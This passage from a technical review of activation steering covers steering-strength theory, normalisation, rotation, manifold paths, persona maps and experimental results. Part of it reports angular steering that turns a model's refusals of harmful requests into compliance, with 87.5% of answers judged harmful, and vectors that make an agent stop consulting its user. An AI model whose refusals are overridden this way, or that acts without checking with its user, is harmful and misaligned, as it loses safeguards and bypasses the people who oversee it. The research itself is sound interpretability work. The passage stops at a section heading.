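If the right side were constant, F would follow the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, fastest around one half, and flattens as it nears 1. In the example, the right side starts at 2.2 and approaches 3, so the curve is slightly distorted but still S-shaped. The right side is always positive because target tokens have positive M and the others don't, so the target's share never falls. The share is therefore a poor warning of overshoot. Between α = 2 and α = 4, it rises from 0.93 to nearly 1, which looks like a small improvement, but the model loses most of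 its remaining variety.

As the push gets stronger, the probability of every other concept eventually falls to zero, because the tokens with the highest M all belong to the target. (According to one sentence in the paper, some of these concepts return to their unsteered probability, but the paper's formula and proof give zero.) A concept's probability can rise before it falls, as it does for "hey", and the slides of a talk on the work by Taimeskhanov and colleagues include a plot of a concept that follows this pattern.

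Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, arrived at the same kind of curve by another route. They treat a persona as a hypothesis in which the model has some degree of belief. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the hypothesis, and steering changes how plausible it was to begin with. On the log scale the two simply add up:

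log-odds of the persona = aα + b + gNᵏ

Here N is the number of examples and a, b, g and k are constants fitted to the data, with k below 1 because each further example counts for less. They tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions for five personas, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. Each prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers. When they fitted the formula on some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. A few more examples can thus replace a somewhat stronger push, and near the steep part of the curve a small change in either can make the model adopt the persona. The formula stopped working at strengths beyond about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others.

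### The price in prediction

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a body of text. For each token in the text, take the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, change the sign, and average over all tokens. For a weak push, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

with the variance computed from the unsteered probabilities after each context and then averaged over contexts. The rise has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach. Near the bottom of a valley the ground is almost level, so a short step in any direction costs very little.

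In the greeting example the variance is 0.45, so the estimated rise is 0.226α². At α = 0.1 the estimate is 0.0023 and the exact rise is 0.0024. At α = 1 the estimate is 0.23 and the exact rise is 0.42, so the estimate is too low by nearly a factor of two. Making the push ten times stronger makes the exact rise about 170 times larger.

A small push can be worthwhile because, near α = 0, the persona's share grows in proportion to α, while the increase in cross-entropy grows only in proportion to α². At α = 0.1, the share of the two pirate words has already risen from 0.10 to 0.12, with almost no increase in cross-entropy. The balance gets worse with every further step, because the share cannot exceed 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit in the simplified model.

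### What normalisation changes

In a real transformer the cost does have a ceiling, because of the rescaling step that the usual description of a layer leaves out. Before attention or the MLP reads the residual stream, the model normalises it, and it does so once more before computing the scores. A common version is

normalised h = √d × h / (length of h)

followed by multiplication with fixed learned weights, where d is how many numbers the activation has. Whatever the length of h, the result before the learned weights has the length √d. Only the direction of the activation gets through.

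Suppose steering adds αv at some layer. After the last layer, the residual stream is the sum of the original activation, αv, and whatever the later layers added. Those layers take normalised activations as input, so their contribution stays within fixed bounds however large α is. As α grows, αv therefore becomes much larger than the other terms, and after the final normalisation only the direction of v remains.

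For example, suppose activations have only three numbers. Let two prompts produce (3, 4, 0) and (−3, 0, 4), and let v be (0, 0.6, 0.8). The table shows each activation after steering, scaled to a length of 1. It leaves out the contribution of later layers and the learned weights.

| α | First prompt | Second prompt | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | (−0.60, 0.00, 0.80) | −0.36 |
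| 2 | (0.48, 0.84, 0.26) | (−0.46, 0.19, 0.87) | 0.15 |
| 20 | (0.13, 0.70, 0.70) | (−0.13, 0.51, 0.85) | 0.94 |
| 200 | (0.01, 0.61, 0.79) | (−0.01, 0.59, 0.81) | 0.999 |

At α = 200 the prompt has almost no effect on the model's output. As α grows further, each token's probability approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on the prompt or on the text the model has already generated, so the model ends up sampling every token from the same distribution. Cross-entropy levels off because the probabilities stop changing. This limit differs slightly from that of the simplified model, where the tokens with the highest M end up with all the probability and the prompt still determines how tied tokens share it. In a transformer, a larger set of tokens can keep some probability, but the prompt doesn't affect their probabilities.

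The breakdown that Bigelow and colleagues observed fits this account. At the largest steering strengths they tested, the probability of the persona's answer fell to 0.5, even with very many examples in the prompt. The persona in their data answers "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half. If a model no longer responds to the question, it gives "yes" the same probability every time, so the average probability of the persona's answer is 0.5, however likely "yes" is. Bigelow and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and a model answering at random would produce the same figure.

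The proof covers the limit as α goes to infinity. It doesn't give the α at which the prompt's influence fades, which depends on the length of v, among other things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues went up to α = 200 for most of their plots, but up to 2,000 for vectors they had scaled to a standard length.

### Tests on eleven models

The theorems about rising and falling tokens hold for the simplified model, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested them on eleven real models. These ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to Qwen 3 8B, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered toward twelve concepts: eight character traits or moods (such as evil, joy, lying and apathy), sycophancy, and three topics (mathematics, coding and medicine). For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts in which it defined the concept and then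 spoke as if it were the concept. The contrasting set was usually 500 texts that the model being steered produced from an empty prompt.

They then tracked the eight most probable tokens at α = 200. With steering at middle and late layers, most of these tokens rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising, as the theorem predicts. The words that dominated at α = 200 clearly belonged to the concept, as their selection shows.

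| Concept | Probable next tokens at α = 200 |
|---|---|
| Joy | happiness, ecstatic, joyful, laughter |
| Evil | horrifying, destruction, terror, murderous |
| Humorous | comedic, silly, hilarious, fidget |
| Apathetic | okay, yeah, whatnot, probably |
| Sycophancy | you, superior, brilliant, impeccable |
| Lying | absurd, thieves, truth, spiritual |
| Mathematics | algebra, geometric, irrational, Pythagorean |

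"Hilarious" and "comedic" are words for talking about humour, and a comedian might never use them. They probably appear because each text used to make the vectors began with a definition of its concept. The entries for apathy look more like a character speaking. Those for lying look least like one, perhaps because liars don't use distinctive words.

In the simplified model, the tokens with the highest M take over. This was also true in the real models when the team steered at the final layer, but not in general when they steered at intermediate layers, where most people steer. At intermediate layers, the shape of the curves matches the theory, but M doesn't reliably predict which tokens will dominate. The match was worse still at early layers, where many of the dominant tokens had nothing to do with the concept.

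To test the S-shaped curve, the team sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Concepts such as joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and the results for Llama 2 were less consistent. Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, for example, the first rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions with examples removed most of that rise. In other cases, punctuation became the most probable token over some range of α.

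The judge also had instructions to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. "Blood guilt cruel punish hurt abuse revenge" therefore counts as a success, and the curve can stay high long after the text has become incoherent. When judges rate how well an answer expresses a trait, the score tends to fall again.

The predictions about cross-entropy held up best. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest near α = 0 in all the models, rose on both sides and then levelled off. A model steered toward evil also scored lower on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%, as α grew.

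### What the assumptions leave out

The least realistic assumption is that the vocabulary divides neatly into separate concepts, but much of the theory holds without it. The result that token probabilities rise and fall depends only on the multiplication by exp(αM). The claims that other tokens peak earlier and that the target's share never falls do use the separate concepts, but they require only that M be positive for target tokens and not for others.

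A more serious problem is that many personas are not sets of words. In Bigelow and colleagues' questions, a psychopath says "yes" to some statements and "no" to others. Adding a fixed αM to the score of "yes" would help on half of the questions and hurt on the other half, and it could never make a model that mostly disagrees with the persona mostly agree. Yet steering reduced the number of examples the model needed before it mostly agreed. The later layers must therefore combine the vector with the question to produce the persona's answer. The simplified model has no later layers, so it describes vocabulary and tone better than opinions or character.

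In the claim that steering "necessarily degrades global performance", performance means predicting text like the training data. A perfectly trained model cannot improve at this, so any change would make it worse. But someone who asks for a pirate does not want typical web text. Suppose that pirates say "hello" 20% of the time and "ahoy" and "arr" 40% each. The three-word model's cross-entropy on their greetings is 2.6 without steering, falls to a minimum of 1.1 at α = 1.5, and rises to 2.8 at α = 4. By this measure, the moderate push is a large improvement, and the strong one is slightly worse than no push. Real models aren't perfectly trained either, so a very weak push could happen to help even on ordinary text.

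There is also a competing explanation for the damage. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on pairs of answers, one showing a concept such as power seeking and the other its opposite. As α grew, the log-odds between the two answers rose in a straight line, then flattened. The probability of giving either answer, rather than something else, was highest near α = 0 and declined from there. αM predicts the straight part. In the simplified model the line would continue forever, but normalisation would flatten it.

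Xu and colleagues attribute the bend to something else. In their view a strong push takes the activation out of the region that the model learned to handle in training, so the later layers can no longer interpret it properly. They express this with a factor D(α) that is close to 1 for weak pushes and shrinks toward 0 for strong ones:

log-odds = (aα + b) × D(α) + c

The formula explains more than 95% of the variation in most of their settings and 83% in the worst. But D has adjustable constants of its own, separate ones for positive and negative α, and a flexible formula will fit many smooth curves. They also inferred D from the curves instead of measuring how far the activations were from the region. The log-odds settle at a constant under both this explanation, where they reach c once D is zero, and normalisation. Both explanations may be correct, and telling them apart requires looking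 at the activations as well as the answers.

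## Direction, length and the regions where activations normally lie

An activation has a direction and a length, and adding a steering vector usually changes both. A strong push could change either one enough to move the activation outside the region where activations lie when the model runs without steering.

### What one push does to an activation

Suppose an activation has length 80 and the steering vector is at a right angle to it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so this is a reasonable case to start from. The activation and the push form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the steered activation is the long side. For a push of length p,

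new length = √(80² + p²)

angle turned = arctan(p / 80)

| Push | Relative strength | Angle turned | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 27° | 89 |
| 80 | 1 | 45° | 113 |
| 160 | 2 | 63° | 179 |
| 800 | 10 | 84° | 804 |

As the push grows, its main effect shifts from turning the activation to lengthening it. Increasing the push from 160 to 800 turns the activation by only another 21° but makes it more than four times as long. The total turn approaches 90° without reaching it, and near that limit the prompt has almost no influence on the output.

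The same push affects other activations differently. If an activation also has length 80 but points partly away from the steering vector, at 120° to it, a push of 80 turns it by 60° and leaves its length unchanged. A push of 40 shortens it to 69. A single value of α therefore produces different turns and changes of length across the tokens of one answer.

### Rotating instead of adding

Rotating an activation changes its direction but not its length. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) prefer rotation to addition for two reasons. Activation length grew roughly exponentially with depth in the six models they tested, so a value of α that turns activations sharply at an early layer hardly turns them at a late one. Normalisation also discards the length.

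Their method works in a plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is the steering direction. To get the other, b₂, they compute the steering direction separately at every layer, find the main way in which these versions differ, and adjust the result so that it is at a right angle to b₁. The program then splits each activation h into the part that lies in the plane, q, and everything else. It turns q to a chosen angle θ and leaves the rest alone:

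steered h = h − q + (length of q) × (cos θ × b₁ + sin θ × b₂)

For example, suppose the activation is h = (3, 4, 12), and its first two numbers are its coordinates in the plane. The part of h in the plane, q, has length 5, and rotating q to θ = 0° changes h to (5, 0, 12). The length of h is 13 both before and after the rotation.

The projection on the steering direction has risen from 3 to 5, the highest value any angle can give. Rotation changes the direction of the activation's component in the plane but not its length, so the projection can't exceed that length, whereas addition has no such limit. Vu and Nguyen also tested an adaptive version that rotates an activation only if its projection on the steering direction is positive.

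They used the method mainly to control refusal, on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As they moved the angle around the circle in steps of 10°, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. When asked to build a hoax website, Qwen 2.5 7B refused at 20°, hedged and then described one at 100°, and complied openly at 200°. At 300° it offered to build a website about spotting misinformation instead.

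Rotation steered no more strongly than well-tuned addition. On Qwen 2.5 7B, one classifier labelled 87.5% of the answers harmful with either method. Rotation's advantage is that it needs only one angle between 0° and 360°, while addition needed a separate strength, with no upper limit, for each layer.

Text quality stayed high, at least with the adaptive version. Vu and Nguyen measured the steered text's perplexity (e raised to the cross-entropy) under the unsteered model. A perplexity of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, perplexity was 2.6 without steering and at most 2.7 anywhere on the circle. It reached 33.5 when they instead rotated in the plane containing the steering direction and the whole current activation, which is the plane that addition moves in. For Gemma 2 9B, the highest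 values were 2.3 on the circle and 35.1 in the other plane.

These figures are good evidence for using the fixed plane but not for keeping the length constant, because both versions did that. The ceiling may explain much of the difference. Only part of the activation turns in the fixed plane, whereas all of it turns in the other plane. Even in the fixed plane, the two models with 3 billion parameters wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles without the adaptive rule, including refusal phrases in languages the user had not used.

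The closest this work comes to steering toward a persona is its emotion tests. When asked how it was feeling, a model steered to 0° answered "nothing left to feel anymore. just numb." At 230° it was "absolutely fabulous and full of joy". The happiness score rose gradually between 0° and 140°, which suggests that rotation can change mood gradually. But the tests scored only emotion, so they can't show how much the rotation reduced the quality of the answers.

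### What the length contributes

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the assumptions behind rotation on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, SST-2 and IMDB contain positive and negative film reviews, and CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic. For each dataset, they built a steering vector from 256 pairs of examples and applied it three quarters of the way through the model.

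Activations vary in length, so they don't all lie near a single sphere. While the chat versions of Llama and Qwen generated text, the standard deviation of the length was 11 to 16% of its average. It was 21% for Gemma 2 9B and 90% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. With an average of 80 and Gemma's spread, many activations would have lengths between 63 and 97, and a perpendicular push of 40 would turn an activation of length 63 by 32° and one of length 97 by 22°. A rotation can still keep each activation's own length, but the spread shows that a model can work with a range of lengths.

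The other assumption, that an activation's direction carries the information about a concept, held up much better. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes to tell, for instance, positive reviews from negative ones. One probe used the full activation, another used the activation scaled to length 1, and a third used only the length. On SST-2 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they were right 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% of the time, respectively, where guessing gives 50%. Across all models and datasets, removing the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the probes that used only the length were never more than 58% accurate.

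To test whether keeping the length fixed has drawbacks, they rotated every activation to a chosen concept score (its cosine similarity with the steering direction) and then multiplied its length by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The table shows how many times higher the perplexity on Wikipedia text was than without steering, and how many percentage points the models gained on the four tasks. The angles assume an activation that starts at a right angle to the steering vector.

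| Concept score | Angle turned | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Task gain, same length | Task gain, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.10 times | 1.12 times | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.71 times | 1.69 times | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 7.98 times | 6.21 times | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 151.8 times | 83.5 times | 3.5 | 4.8 |

When steering turns the activation only slightly, its length hardly matters. But at a concept score of 0.7, keeping the activation's length constant gives nearly twice the perplexity of stretching it by a factor of 1.2, and the stretched version was better in all 70 test runs. Since 1.2 was the largest factor tested, stretching the activation further might work even better.

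The angle matters far more than the length, though. Even with the best length, a turn of 44° made the perplexity 84 times higher, too high for usable text. The turn also reduced the task gain, which was smaller at 0.7 than at 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, was especially sensitive. Its perplexity was 453 times higher at constant length and 282 times higher with stretching, so stretching lessened the damage from strong steering but didn't prevent it.

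The next layer normalises its input, so it receives the same numbers whatever the activation's length. The effect of length must therefore come from what later layers add to the residual stream. Rotating an activation of length 80 by 45° leaves 57 units of the original and puts another 57 along the steering vector. (The two parts are at right angles, so the total length is still 80.) Adding the steering vector to reach the same angle leaves all 80 units of the original in place. The later layers' contributions don't shrink after rotation, so they can outweigh the weakened original more easily. Stretching the rotated activation by 1.2 raises the original's part to 68 units.

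Aparin and Gaintseva offer a similar hypothesis, that length acts as a kind of capacity and a strong concept forced into a fixed length crowds out the context. They compared addition with rotation, choosing α separately for each token so that both methods reached the same concept score. Addition caused much less damage, which is consistent with both accounts. It also preserved more of the models' accuracy on MMLU.

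One of their results fits less well. When they added the vector in the ordinary way, with the same α for every token, and then scaled each activation back to its original length, the output hardly changed. Turning every token's activation by the same angle, also at constant length, did much more harm, so how the turning is spread over the tokens must matter too. The first token of the prompt may be part of the reason, because its activation is often far longer than the others in Llama and Qwen. Adding the same vector to every token barely turns this long activation, whereas the fixed-angle method turns it as much as any other.

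Aparin and Gaintseva rotated whole activations in the residual stream at one layer, while Vu and Nguyen rotate a small part of the normalised copy that attention and the MLP read, at every layer. Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments therefore do not refute the published version of Angular Steering. The experiments tested truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, not personas, so the perplexities in the table do not give safe limits for a persona.

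### Paths that follow a curve

An activation can have an ordinary length and the intended concept score and still lie outside the region where the model normally operates. When Aparin and Gaintseva held both constant and rotated the rest of the activation, which carries the context, by about 11°, perplexity rose by around 22%. The rise was larger when they rotated it toward directions in which activations normally vary a lot, although they tried only a few directions of each kind.

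In a few cases, researchers know the shape of the region where activations normally lie. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each of the seven answers. The averages formed a loop in calendar order, and they fitted a smooth curve through them. Such a curve, or its equivalent with more dimensions, is called a manifold.

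A perfect circle shows why this is awkward for a fixed steering vector. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at about 51°, the vector can be the step from Monday to Tuesday. Starting from Monday, one step lands on Tuesday. Two steps reach an angle between Tuesday and Wednesday, but at a distance of 1.6 from the centre, well outside the circle. Further steps move the activation away from every day, and its angle approaches 116°. Thursday is at 154°, so no multiple of the vector can turn Monday's activation to that angle.

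Cutting across the circle in a straight line from Monday to Thursday has a different problem, because the line's midpoint is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where all seven days are almost equally far away.

Wurgaft and colleagues observed much the same in the real model. They moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, in a straight line or along the curve, and recorded the probability of each day. Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, which they call "teleportation". In some of their tasks, words unrelated to the question became more probable near the midpoint than any single correct type of answer.

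They also measured how much the model's probabilities differed from those it produces without intervention, summed over the whole path. A lower total indicates a more natural result.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The same team trained a small video model on a game in which a car climbs out of a valley. The curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill, while the straight path produced blurred images in which the car had no clear position, until it appeared at the destination. The blur illustrates what can happen when an activation falls between two familiar states and the model has learned only the states themselves.

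Fitting the curve required knowing the right answer to each question, the order of the answers, and whether they form a loop. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed these requirements by training a separate network to estimate how much the model's output changes between any two activations. Their paths reached the intended answer on all four tasks. The paths were 12 times as natural as the alternatives for weekdays and 2.4 times as natural for months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a useful approximation of a smooth surface can be learned, not that the model contains a true one.

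Personas are a harder case than weekdays. A weekday is one of seven tokens in a known order, so a single prediction shows whether steering worked. Personas have no known order, and each appears over many sentences. Wurgaft and colleagues express the same reservation and list sycophancy and refusal among the concepts still to be tested.

### Mapping two thousand personas

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) looked for curved structure in personas. They assembled about 2,000 personas, three quarters from a collection of synthetic descriptions and the rest from literature. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B each answered 40 questions in every persona. For each persona, they averaged the activations at the last token of the answers, then subtracted the activations for answers given without a persona.

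Two statistical methods estimate that these averages vary locally in 15 to 23 dimensions, depending on the model and layer. The full activations have about 4,000 dimensions, so the personas occupy a small part of the space. But even 15 is three times the five traits that many persona vectors use, which may help explain why pushing on one trait disturbs the others.

The program measures distance along the supposed surface by linking each persona to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. It counts steps as longer in directions in which nearby personas rarely differ. Professions such as teacher and engineer formed dense clusters, while fictional characters were more isolated.

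The team tested whether this distance predicts behaviour. Each test item had three personas, two that answer questions about everyday situations similarly and one that answers very differently. A distance passes an item if it puts the two similar personas closer together, which guessing would do half the time.

| Distance | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
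| Straight line, directions rescaled | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Along the surface | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Measuring distance along the surface instead of in a straight line improves accuracy by 5 to 6 points, but more than a third of that gain comes from rescaling the directions, which involves no curvature. The test items were also designed to be easy, with the similar persona drawn from the closest 5% in behaviour and the different one from the furthest 20%. People agreed with the intended answer 86% of the time. A distance that gets two thirds of such items right is better than chance but still a rough guide to how characters behave.

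The gain varied across pairs. For Llama, it was 11.7 points in the quarter of pairs where the route along the surface was longest relative to the straight line, and 1.4 points in the quarter where the two lengths were closest. A curved surface would explain this pattern, but the ratio of the lengths does not establish curvature by itself, because a route through scattered points zigzags even in flat space. The team tested its method on artificial two-dimensional surfaces with 5,000 points, where the estimated distances correlated with the true ones at up to 0.94. The team expects the estimates to be less accurate for the 2,000 personas, because their points are much sparser in around 20 dimensions.

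### From a pediatrician to a trial lawyer

The map can also guide steering from one persona to another. The straight method mixes the two persona vectors in changing proportions. The curved method smooths the route through neighbouring personas into a curve and takes its vectors from that curve. One example steers the model from a pediatrician who avoids conflict to a confrontational trial lawyer, with each responding to public criticism from a colleague. Halfway along the straight line, the model's output included "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism", followed by each position in turn. Halfway along the curve, the output was a plan to "acknowledge the valid points calmly" and answer the rest with evidence at a later meeting.

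To test this more widely, the team chose 50 pairs of personas with strongly curved routes, 50 with nearly straight ones and 100 at random. They generated at least 20 turns of dialogue at each of ten points between the two personas in a pair. A consistency score, with a maximum of 1, measured how similar the replies at each point were to one another. These are the averages for the strongly curved pairs.

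| Path between personas | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Hops between known personas | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Smoothed curve | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

A straight line between two vectors passes through shorter ones. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71. Rotating the vector avoids this shortening, but it improved the scores by just 0.02 or 0.03. Moving from one known persona to the next improved them much more. In this experiment, staying near characters the model can already play mattered more than keeping the vector long enough.

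The straight line did worst in the middle, where its consistency score fell to 0.43, from 0.72 at either end. On the curve, the score fell only to 0.66. The score doesn't measure coherence in the usual sense, since a character who repeated one bland sentence would do very well on it. But the curve also did better on other measures. On PersonaGym, an outside test that rates personas from 1 to 5, it raised the averages for strongly curved pairs from 3.12 to 3.71 on Llama, from 2.98 to 3.58 on Qwen and from 2.85 to 3.42 on Mistral.

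Three psychology students also rated 100 dialogues for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the curve 3.91 and the straight line 3.18 for the strongly curved pairs, and 3.72 and 3.65 for the nearly straight pairs. The sample is small, but these ratings make it less likely that the benefit exists only in the team's own metrics. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody knows yet whether larger ones would show the same advantage.

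The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about overshoot: both paths start and end with the same vectors, so Xu, Xu and Wu improved only the characters between the pediatrician and the lawyer. Their program still multiplies the chosen vector by a strength and adds it to the activation. Someone who wants only the lawyer would use the same vector with either method, and doubling the strength would push the activation past the lawyer in a straight line. A path through known personas gives no guidance in regions without any, which may be a practical problem for the default Assistant, because Lu and colleagues found it close to one end of their main persona axis.

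## What experiments found as the push grew

To test stronger pushes, researchers usually keep the steering vector fixed, raise α in steps and have a judge model score the answers. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) did this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours covered persona archetypes such as pirates and vegan advocates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, style rules such as double spacing, and public figures such as Marie Curie. Bas and Novak built each vector in the usual way, added it at layer 15 and tried strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

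For most behaviours, the trait score peaked at low or moderate strengths and then fell, the same inverted U as in *What Can We Actually Steer?* That paper appears to be an earlier report of the same experiments, so the two should not count as separate evidence. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased and were close to zero at the highest strengths. A few traits, mostly formatting rules, kept improving with stronger steering.

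### Why the trait score comes down again

The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts an S-shaped curve, in which the persona's share of the probability rises and stays high. This differs from Bas and Novak's result mostly because the two judges scored answers differently. The judge used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Bas and Novak's judge had a rubric for each trait and rated how strongly the whole answer showed it, so broken text scores little or nothing for a pirate persona, even if it is full of nautical words.

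Suppose, for simplicity, that an unreadable answer scores 0 and a readable one scores 100 if it is in character. The average trait score is then the share of answers that lean toward the persona multiplied by the share that are still readable. With invented numbers:

| Strength | Leaning toward the persona | Still readable | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 98% | 20 |
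| 4 | 80% | 90% | 72 |
| 6 | 98% | 50% | 49 |
| 8 | 100% | 10% | 10 |

The pull toward the persona never weakens here, but the trait score peaks at a strength of 4 because the judge gives unreadable answers lower scores. One answer in ten is already unreadable at that strength, so a builder who picks the strength with the highest trait score accepts some unreadable answers.

Both shapes appear in one experiment from Yap (2026), *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, acted as an agent with tools to run code, search the web, read and write files, and ask the user a question. Yap ran it on 50 scenarios, once without steering and once under each of 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

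Yap built the vectors with a sparse autoencoder and a linear probe rather than taking simple differences of averages. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a short list of active features chosen from thousands. Yap then trained the probe to find which features went with a trait such as autonomy, and translated the probe's weights back into a direction in the residual stream. The table shows the results of adding the autonomy vector at every token. Questions and tool calls are averages per scenario.

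| α | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

One of Yap's measures counts an agent as autonomous whenever it asks the user nothing. By that measure, the agent becomes autonomous at α = 2 and stays that way at every higher strength. If autonomy instead means getting on with the work, it peaks at α = 2 or 3 and is gone by 5. The results differ because an agent that has stopped working altogether still gets a full score on the first measure, which is a risk whenever a persona is measured by the absence of some behaviour.

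Yap reports most results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. At α = 2, the effect on tool calls other than questions was large (d = 1.01). With 50 scenarios, the plausible range is 0.60 to 1.43.

### No common safe strength

Yap's five vectors broke down at different strengths and in different ways. The deference vector worked best when Yap added it only while the model read the prompt. Of the three strengths tested, only α = 2 was much use. The vector's effect on independent tool calls rose from 0.23 at α = 1 to 0.80 at α = 2, then fell to −0.14 at α = 3, where the agent made no tool call in 84% of scenarios.

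Even the deference vector is hard to call a success. Yap built it for deference, which means taking instructions literally and not challenging them. Adding it made the agent ask the user less and act more. All five vectors reduced questions at α = 2, whatever their intended trait, and Yap concludes that they share one underlying disposition to act or to ask. The flaw in the autonomy measure probably exaggerates the overlap. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking had the largest effects on that measure (1.29 each), but they mostly stopped the agent from asking questions without making it do much else.

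The vector for eagerness to use tools at first seemed to have the opposite effect. The share of scenarios with no tool call rose from 38% to 52% at α = 1 and 58% at α = 2, so a builder who stopped there might have concluded that the vector didn't work. At α = 3 the share fell to 26% and the agent averaged 4.26 calls per scenario, up from 1.34, but 88% of those calls were web searches. This resembles the three-word pirate example, in which the most typical word eventually crowds out the others.

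Yap describes that last push as 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream. This could mean the length of a whole activation or the typical size of one of its 2,048 numbers. If it means the length, the relative strength is 12.8, enough to swamp the original activation. If it means the typical size of one number, the relative strength is 12.8/√2048, or about 0.28, which would be unremarkable.

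Values of α are also hard to compare across studies. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* reports that answers from Llama 3.3 70B turned into gibberish once α went beyond 0.4 in either direction, while Bas and Novak tried strengths up to 20. The first study's Big Five vectors came from a regression that predicted the personality scores of 406 fictional characters from the model's activations, so a vector's length does not measure the distance between two personas. The study also added a vector at every layer, though only at the last token of the prompt, so the effects could build up from layer to layer.

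Bas and Novak tested whether the gap between the positive and negative examples behind a vector predicts how well the vector works, which would save a lot of trial and error. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between this gap and the trait score was −0.045, which is practically zero. With only 50 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24.

The test could also miss a real relationship. A wider gap between the activations gives a longer vector, which pushes harder at the same α, and a harder push helps below the peak but hurts above it. It is also unclear which gap was used, because the paper describes it in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the examples' trait scores.

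The amount of data did matter in Bas and Novak's tests with a vegan persona. Vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from many kept improving as α rose. Bas and Novak suggest that 10 examples are enough to find the direction, and that 100 or more reduce the noise and so allow a stronger push. Steering improved as they added examples, even though the gap between the two sets of activations shrank.

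A vector computed from fewer examples can be longer without moving the activation any further toward the persona. Suppose the true step toward the persona has length 4, and chance differences among 10 examples add an error of length 6 at a right angle to it. With 100 examples, the error shrinks by a factor of √10, to 1.9. The 10-example vector then has length 7.2 and the 100-example vector 4.4. At α = 1, both move the activation 4 units toward the persona, but the 10-example vector also moves it 6 units sideways, compared with 1.9 for the other. The sideways movement doesn't strengthen the persona and may well harm the text.

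### Who answers when the model leaves the Assistant

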